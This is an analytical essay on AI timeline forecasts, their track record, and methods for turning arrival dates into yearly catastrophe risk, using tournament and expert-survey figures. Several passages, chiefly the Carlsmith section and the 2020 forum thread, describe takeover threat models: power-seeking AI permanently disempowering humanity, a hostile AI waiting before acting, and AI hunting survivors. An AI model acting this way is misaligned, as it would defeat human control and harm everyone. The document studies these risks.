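| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
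| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because two errors partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high.

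Revenue forecasts were the least accurate among those for quantities that matter to the economy. The starting figure was out of date, but even someone who knew the correct one, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the five tests.

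Respondents also underestimated one danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and the company did. Many doubted that AI could devise new threats, and that doubt still seems right, but they also didn't expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help.

People who expected HLMI early did no better on the test questions than the others, even in a year of rapid progress. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 and the others +0.059, with individual scores running from about −6 to 2. The difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.39).

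This result makes sense if people who forecast early and late dates disagree mainly about what the tests show. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how much closer progress on such tests brings AGI. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores can't settle that disagreement.

### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, have checked its numerical predictions against events. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. A preliminary update in July raised it to 0.75, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 0.7 to 0.9 in August.

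The scenario's least accurate forecast was that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 0.75 in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, though they published the individual results.

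At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. At 0.8, it would run from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. A pace below 1 counts only mildly against the scenario, because its authors presented it as faster than their median expectation. Still, it predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and during that year its authors moved their own forecasts to later dates.

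*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Optimists who missed their dates

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He says that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

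AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By August 2026, this small unofficial tracker had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year, by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists.

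These assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as a failure in the ledger but a near success by Todd's rule. The ledger also lists the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than typical ones. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for the years 2018 to 2025.

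Some early AI researchers made forecasts that were wrong by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had watched programs prove theorems and play chess, and assumed that they would soon be able to do the rest of human work.

### Little change in output and employment

Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he expected AI to replace radiologists within about five years. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now says he was wrong because cheaper interpretation led hospitals to order more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. His forecast of the technology was much better, since AI did get good at reading scans.

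Most forecasters have avoided this mistake in recent years. Todd notes that they expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and so finds the lack of growth and job losses more puzzling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark". This is a fair criticism of some of the dates in the ledger, but many forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

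AI revenue has grown faster than forecast, which seems to contradict the picture of impressive but little-used AI. But it is still too small to show up in GDP. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. That is less than a thousandth of world output, which is well over $100 trillion. If their revenue kept multiplying by 4.8 every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $11 trillion in three years, or roughly a tenth of today's world output, and the effect on GDP would be obvious.

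The fact that the economy still looks normal in 2026 is only weak evidence for late forecasts over early ones. Todd, who argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Normal output and employment would be stronger evidence for the late forecasts if they continued after AI could do most office work.

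### Whether to move every date earlier

Forecasters have moved their AI dates both earlier and later. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the Metaculus date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. That date has since moved slightly later, and the researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions in both 2016 and 2019 moved theirs later by 14 years. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, but this record doesn't clearly show that all dates should move earlier.

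The size of the correction is even harder to justify than its direction. Todd expected AI to take about five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, but it reached 94% in 13 months, roughly five times as fast. Dividing the expert panel's forecast of 24 years to AGI by five gives 2031. On SWE-bench Verified, however, progress in mid-2025 was only about a fifth of what AI 2027 had predicted, and multiplying the 24 years by five gives around 2150. Neither calculation is sensible, but they show how much the corrected date depends on which test one picks.

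Most of the scored questions also concern tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks developers can most easily train AI to do. Several of the misses occurred because, as Todd explains, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year. The 2027 forecasts already extend the faster trend, so moving them earlier because older forecasts ignored it would count the same evidence twice.

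There is a stronger case for correcting the expert panel's near-term forecasts. AI nearly reached the panel's figure for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed, and the panel had also underestimated progress on coding a few months earlier. Even the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts much faster progress, gave little probability to the speed-up that METR's study implied in November. These results are good reasons to expect capable coding and research systems sooner than the panel does, but weaker reasons to change the dates for the automation of all occupations, because that also depends on robots and on abilities that none of these tests measure.

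In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks, so a good short-range record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's long-range views. Von Foerster's population curve shows that a forecast can agree closely with the data for decades and still miss its date. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

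## Turning an arrival date into a risk curve

To turn an arrival distribution into a risk curve, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the breakthrough is to cause a catastrophe, how soon the catastrophe would follow, and how much danger comes from other sources.

### The calculation

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe in year t is:

f(t) = Σ a(s) × c(s) × d(t − s)

The Σ means that one works out the product for every year s up to and including t, then adds the results. The other symbols are:

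- f(t): the chance, as seen from today, that AI causes a catastrophe in year t
- a(s): the chance that the breakthrough comes in year s, from the arrival distribution
- c(s): the chance that a breakthrough in year s leads to a catastrophe, however long that takes
- d(t − s): the share of those catastrophes that happen t − s years after the breakthrough

The sum includes earlier years because a catastrophe in 2040 could result from a breakthrough in 2040, 2039 or 2030. If a catastrophe can only happen in the same year as the breakthrough, the formula reduces to a(t) × c(t).

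*Survivorship curves and existential risk* defines a quantity like f(t) as the event density. Dividing it by the chance that humanity has survived until time t gives the hazard rate. The two are nearly equal as long as cumulative risk stays below about 10%.

Adding up f(t) for every year to T gives F(T), the cumulative risk from AI. Including other dangers gives:

R(T) = 1 − (1 − F(T)) × (1 − b)^n

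Here R(T) is the cumulative risk from all causes, b is the background risk per year and n is the number of years. The formula multiplies the chances of survival because humanity has to survive both AI and everything else. It assumes that the breakthrough does not change the background risk, which may well be wrong.

### Two forecasts with the same total

Take two invented forecasts, one early and one late. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe on arrival is 10% whatever the date, with no delay and no background risk.

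| Period | Early: chance of arrival | Early: AI risk per year | Late: chance of arrival | Late: AI risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 30% | 0.75% | 5% | 0.125% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 0.075% | 35% | 0.175% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 0.025% | 25% | 0.0625% |
| Later or never | 15% | – | 15% | – |

The early forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival over the four years from 2027 to 2030, or 7.5% a year. AI risk is a tenth of that, or 0.75% a year. Both forecasts give an 85% chance of arrival by 2100, so cumulative AI risk by then is 8.5% in each. But by the end of 2040, it is 6% in the early forecast and 2.5% in the late one.

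The yearly risk peaks in 2027–2030 in the early forecast and in 2031–2040 in the late one. In the late forecast, arrival is more likely in 2041–2060 than in 2031–2040, but that chance is spread over twenty years instead of ten, so each year carries less risk.

These are the risks as seen from today. As with arrival dates, the risk for a given year is higher if the breakthrough has not come before that year begins. In the late forecast, the AI risk for 2060 would then be 0.42% instead of 0.175%, because only 41.75% of the original probability would be left.

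How much background risk matters depends on what it includes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003% a year. Adding this risk raises the total risk by 2100 only from 8.5% to 8.7%. Ord's estimates for other future dangers, including engineered pandemics, come to about 8% over a century. Spreading that evenly over the years raises the total to about 14%. But dangerous new technologies also have arrival dates, so it would be better to give each one its own a(s) and c(s).

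### The delay between arrival and catastrophe

If half of the catastrophes happen in the year of the breakthrough and the other half ten years later, the yearly risk in the early forecast becomes 0.375% in 2027–2030, drops to 0.15% in 2031–2036 and rises to 0.525% in 2037–2040. The last four years are now the most dangerous, although the breakthrough is still most likely before 2031. The total risk by 2100 hardly changes, because only a few of the catastrophes move into the next century.

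There is little evidence about the real delay. If the danger comes from superintelligence, part of the delay is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave this step a 10% chance of taking less than two years and a 75% chance of taking less than 30. On those figures, if human-level AI arrived in 2030, a quarter of the danger would come after 2060. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion would put most of the danger within a few years of human-level AI.

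### If later arrival is safer

The two totals are equal only because the chance of catastrophe is always 10%. Suppose instead that people use the extra time to make AI safer, so that the chance falls from 10% to 2%. The last two columns show how much each period adds to the total risk.

| Breakthrough comes in | Chance of catastrophe | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
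| 2031–2040 | 8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 2041–2060 | 5% | 0.75% | 1.75% |
| 2061–2100 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Total by 2100 | | 6.35% | 4.35% |

With these numbers, the early forecast carries nearly half as much risk again as the late one.

Estimating how fast the risk would really fall takes judgement. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He assumes the decline is linear because diminishing returns would slow this research, but more researchers and more relevant experiments would speed it up. With his numbers, the total risk by 2100 is about 27% for the early forecast and 17% for the late one.

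Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls as safety work advances, but measures each drop as a percentage of the current chance. The difference matters for late dates. If the chance starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, it reaches zero after 50 years. If it falls by 2% of its current value each year, the first year's drop is the same, but the chance is still 18% after 50 years.

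The link between arrival date and risk may also be much weaker. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked people how the risk from AI depends on when AGI arrives. His own rough answers fell from 65% for arrival before 2025 to 45% for arrival after 2060. Weighting each answer by his probability of arrival in that period gave him a total risk of 50.45%. Moving from certainty of AGI before 2025 to certainty of AGI after 2060 would have lowered his total by only 20 points. His total has no end date, and about 17 points of it come from AGI after 2060, so it is not comparable with a figure for risk by 2100.

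The chance of catastrophe could even rise over time. McAleese points out that if chips keep getting cheaper, more groups will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some with no safety team. War or worse relations between major powers could also make it harder for countries to cooperate on safety.

### The 2020 forecasting thread

In 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong tried to draw such curves. In *Forecasting thread existential risk*, they estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe (one that causes extinction or destroys humanity's long-term potential) for every period up to 2120, using a tool from the research organisation Ought, which also averaged the results. Across the eight forecasts, the average probability of a catastrophe before 2120 was 19.3%, and the year with the highest risk was 2040. The remaining 80.7% covers both a later catastrophe and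 none at all.

Several participants began with their own distribution for AGI and multiplied it by about 50%. One of them added a small background risk for nuclear war, biological threats and everything else. This participant said that more thought could have moved the 50% to 90% or 10%. If AGI is 80% likely by 2120, for example, that range alone puts AI risk between 8% and 72%.

Another participant who used 50% included a delay between AGI and superintelligence, which they thought would probably be negligible but might last years or decades. They also lowered the 50% over time, because they expected people to increasingly know what they were doing.

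Another approach was to start with a total risk for the century and spread it across the years. One participant took Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks over the next century, lowered it slightly and gave a little more weight to the years when AGI seemed most likely. Keeping the extra weight small makes sense because AI accounts for only about 10 of Ord's 17 percentage points, and there is no obvious reason for the other risks to follow the AGI dates.

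The most elaborate curve combined forecasts from Metaculus. In 2019, its forecasters had given a 9.2% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100, with AI responsible for 7.3%. The participant wanted the chance that everyone would die, so lowered the figures to 6% for AI, 1% for nuclear war and 0.4% for biological risks. For the timing, the participant used Metaculus forecasts of when an AI catastrophe and a war between the great powers would happen. There was no suitable forecast for biological risks, so the participant guessed their dates.

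The participant acknowledged that this way of combining the risks made the total slightly too high. The total was also hard to reconcile with another Metaculus question, on which forecasters put existential risk by 2100 at only 2%. As a reader pointed out, the curve covers only extinction. It leaves out a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential, which AI could cause without killing anybody.

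### Doubts about the timing

Participants were less sure of the dates than of the totals. One had low confidence in the whole forecast, "particularly with respect to the time parameter". Another had drawn a curve that made the 2030s about seven times as dangerous as the 2090s. If the two decades seem equally likely at first, that curve requires evidence favouring the 2030s by seven to one, which the participant did not feel able to claim. But treating all decades equally, including the 2190s, the 2290s and so on, leaves hardly any probability for this century.

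The date of a catastrophe was also ambiguous. One participant used the date when it becomes too late to prevent the catastrophe, rather than when the last human dies. Another argued that people would lose their influence over the future shortly after human-level AGI, even if superintelligence took longer, because an AI would not need overwhelming superiority to take control. Dating the catastrophe by the deaths might put it years or decades later.

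The delay clearly affected at least one curve. The forecaster expected AGI around 2030 and superintelligence within four years of that, but gave a higher risk for the 2040s (11%) than for the 2030s (8%), partly because a hostile AI might wait before acting. The average peak in 2040 therefore combines different ideas of what the catastrophe is and when it happens. With only eight forecasts, one or two more could easily have moved that peak.

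### Counting the same probability twice

The chance of catastrophe in the formula must assume that the breakthrough has happened, but many published estimates don't. A reader of the 2020 thread objected that experts' estimates averaged closer to 30% than 50%. The participant agreed that 40% might have been better, but noted that some of those experts may have allowed for the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence, in which case their estimates conditional on its being built would be higher.

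Ord gives both kinds of estimate. According to the thread, he puts existential risk from AI at 10% this century, and at 20% if the transition to advanced AI happens. These figures are consistent if the transition has a 50% chance of happening this century. Multiplying the 10% by 50% again would halve his estimate of the risk this century to 5%, and using the 20% as that estimate would double it.

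Background risk can cause a similar mistake. Ord's one-in-six estimate already includes AI, so a forecaster who uses it as the background risk and then adds a separate 10% for AI gets a total of 25% instead of about 17%.

Arrival forecasts can also account for the risk that another catastrophe comes first. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* reports that some people in an earlier LessWrong thread on when AGI would arrive gave a catastrophe as one reason it might never arrive. Their probabilities of arrival are already lower because of this, so lowering them again for background risk would count that risk twice. Forecasts from AI Impacts' surveys do need the adjustment, because the surveys ask people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

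### Treating a one-off danger as a yearly rate

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* separates one-off dangers from yearly ones by giving separate estimates for the first ten years of superhuman AI, the first fifty years, and the invention as a whole. The last estimate is normally the highest because it also includes later catastrophes.

People often turn a one-off risk into a yearly rate by accident when they spread a total for the century evenly across the years. In the two-forecast example, an 8.5% total from 2027 to 2100 becomes a constant rate of about 0.12% a year. That is less than a sixth of the risk in the early forecast for 2027–2030, and almost five times too high for the years after 2060.

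The error grows if the curve continues past 2100. At 0.12% a year, the cumulative risk reaches about 70% after a thousand years, but in the example it cannot exceed 10%, because humanity faces the danger only once.

### Using a median instead of the distribution

The danger is spread over all the possible arrival dates, so the median alone doesn't show when it is highest. In the LessWrong thread on AGI dates, the combined median of 14 forecasts was June 2047, but the most likely date was November 2033. If the chance of catastrophe were the same whenever AGI arrived, and any catastrophe followed without delay, the yearly risk would be highest in 2033, and half of the eventual risk would come before June 2047.

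Forecasts with almost the same median can give different risks. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fits curves to several forecasts of transformative AI. The curve based on AI experts gives a 41% chance by 2060, and the one based on Cotra's biological anchors gives 40%. But the experts' curve gives a higher chance by 2036 (25% against 18%) and a lower one by 2100 (69% against 80%). If a tenth of breakthroughs lead to catastrophe, the experts' curve implies about 40% more risk by 2036 (2.5% against 1.8%) but less by 2100.

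*Broad Timelines* divides an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo into American presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms. The median is in the next term, but a government that prepared only for that term would have an almost two-thirds chance of preparing for the wrong one.

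### Mixing definitions of AGI

The arrival date and the chance of catastrophe have to refer to the same event. Combining the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher with someone else's estimate of the danger from superintelligence makes the risk appear too early, unless one also adds the time between the two milestones.

A very demanding definition of arrival causes the opposite problem, making the risk appear too late. If arrival means full automation of all occupations, the formula allows a catastrophe only in or after the year that happens, but AI could cause one long before machines can do every job. A forecaster who uses the formula therefore has to choose an event that comes before most of the danger.

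In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, the discussion that produced the 14 AGI forecasts, one person wrote about transformative AI, while another used a Metaculus definition that meant roughly a single model able to see, talk, act and reason. The organisers found this variety useful because it showed where people disagreed, but a commenter on the follow-up post thought the resulting forecasts were meaningless. AGI could mean a collection of systems that replaces most menial workers and succeeds just over half the time to some people, and to others one system that does everything as well as any human, without special training and at no extra cost.

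### Copying other people's dates

Agreement among ten forecasters is much weaker evidence for a date if nine of them got it from the tenth. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggests that most people who give a date have not worked it out for themselves, and that the community's beliefs about dates may all come from about ten people. People who hear the same date repeatedly then become too confident in it.

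A survey of 91 forum users that month gives this some support. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that respondents most often relied on their own judgement and on Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as on anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Anyone could respond, so the sample may not be typical, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit having no view of their own. Some of the people they relied on probably relied on others in turn.

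Updating on other people's forecasts is often reasonable, but it is easy to count the same argument twice. In the comments on the follow-up post, another commenter combined the researcher Ethan Perez's AGI forecast with a third user's, which moved the median from Perez's original 2046 to 2040. Perez wondered whether the combined forecast was too early, because his own forecast already included a scenario in which existing methods lead to AGI, and the other forecast arguably did too.

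When forecasters copy one another, a risk curve based on their dates can look far more precise than it is. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by ten years. If ten forecasters work independently, the average of their dates is typically wrong by about three years. If they all copy the same person, the average is still typically wrong by ten. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent forecasts will draw a risk peak about three times too narrow and three times too high.

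## Expert forecasts of catastrophe by a given date

Some forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe by each of several dates without forecasting when explosive AI progress will arrive. Their estimates can still be used to study timing, because the increase in probability from one date to the next, divided by the number of years between them, is the average yearly risk in that period.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

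The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the 2022 tournament described earlier, whose participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. It ran from June to October. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (Hadshar's summary swaps the two totals, but its results include answers from 88 superforecasters, so Mandel's version must be right.)

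Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasoning. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used what they call reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

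The table gives each group's median.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

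Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). By their figures, roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

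The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

### The yearly risk between the dates

The average yearly risk between two dates is the constant yearly risk that would give the same chance of getting safely from the first date to the second. For example, AI experts gave humanity a 99.65% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe until 2030 and a 95% chance until 2050. The chance of getting through the twenty years in between is therefore 95/99.65, or 95.3%, which is a risk of about 0.24% a year.

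| | Late 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction caused by AI: AI experts | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.045% |

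The nuclear risk is fairly steady, as expected for a danger that already exists. The AI risk starts much lower and then rises about sixfold for the experts and thirtyfold for the superforecasters, so both groups seem to have expected the danger to come from future technology.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about when extinction was most likely. The experts' yearly risk is highest in 2031–2050, while the superforecasters' is almost five times as high after 2050 as before. This partly reflects when the superforecasters expected AGI, since in the same tournament they gave it a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and eight times by 2100.

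These rates are rough, not least because an average over fifty years can hide a short, sharp peak.

### If AGI arrives by 2070

In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
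|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row covers only people who answered the follow-up, so its figures differ from the main results. Assuming an arrival date for AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate and tripled the experts'. The experts' estimate was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of their disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be.

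Differences in wording may also explain part of the fourfold rise. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, whereas the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, mentioned no cause. If respondents took the follow-up question literally, the right comparison is with the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from all causes, and the AGI date made little or no difference to their forecasts.

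The superforecasters' numbers are hard to reconcile in any case. If AGI by 2070 brings a 1% risk of extinction, an overall risk of 0.225% leaves room for at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by then. A straight line between their AGI forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 43%. (The AGI question had a different definition, which might explain some of this.)

Metaculus forecasters also moved their catastrophe dates when their AI dates changed. Mandel reports that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, they expected an AI catastrophe in July 2050 if one happens this century. By July 2023 they had moved that date to August 2038. Over the same period, their probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. They also cut their estimate of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence from 14 months to eight. Those six months account for very little of the twelve-year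 change, so most of it probably came from expecting AGI sooner.

### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 study

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about major risks. It defined a global catastrophe almost exactly as the 2022 tournament had. The panel gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers for a catastrophe caused by AI, and the yearly risk they imply.

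| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly risk, mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk, 2031–2050 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk, 2051–2100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel placed half of this century's risk after 2050, at least twenty years after AI has caught up with the best humans. People who expect an intelligence explosion instead put most of the danger in the first few years. The panel may have had in mind a danger that lasts as long as powerful AI exists. Its members may also have chosen 1%, 5% and 10% just because they are round numbers.

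With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Dividing the 2% risk from AI with slow progress by that 30% gives a total risk of roughly 7%. Risk from other causes is then about 5% in both cases, so almost all of the extra risk with rapid progress comes from AI. Some panellists doubted that one could separate AI risk from other risks, because they expected AI to play a part in every kind of catastrophe.

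Forecasters on both sides said faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel also forecast such smaller disasters, without assuming either scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, or a yearly risk of 3% until 2031, 5% until 2035 and 4% after that. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

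### Carlsmith's chain of steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, separated the arrival of dangerous AI from what happens next. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans. He called these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

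Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of the six steps in his argument would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier steps were true. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review the argument and give their own estimates. Carlsmith compares their estimates with his in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
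|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power away from almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
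| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Arrival is the first step, so one can replace Carlsmith's 65% with any other forecast. If APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, his total would rise from 5% to only 7.9%. If they had a 30% chance, it would be 2.4%. (This leaves the other steps unchanged, although systems that arrived in 2069 would have little time to cause a catastrophe by 2070.)

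In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Earlier arrival of advanced AI can't explain the whole increase, because his other estimates would put the risk below 10% even if arrival were certain. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, 5% is about 0.1% a year and 10% is about 0.2%, but an estimate for a single date doesn't show which years are the most dangerous.

The superforecasters thought each of the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were more sceptical overall because they gave the last three together a chance of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Part of the difference is ethical, since the last step is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, and Carlsmith is less willing to defer to forecasters on a question like that. He has lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response, mainly because their written arguments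 did not persuade him.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the result too low, as with the argument for less than 1% by 2043. When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, they gave 1%, five times what their steps implied. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. One could instead list everything that must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and multiplying those probabilities would make safety look improbable. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three steps and by estimating the chance of avoiding each one. He got about the same total, but admits that he was already used to his original numbers and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

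*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a median risk estimate of about 9% among other specialists who reviewed the argument. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that roughly one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. Carlsmith's own total ranges from about 1% to 40% when he uses his lowest and highest plausible numbers for every step.

### Disagreement about when

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it comes by then, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both, more than twice the 1% chance they gave of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The two questions are worded differently, but the answers suggest that these forecasters place much of the risk after 2070.

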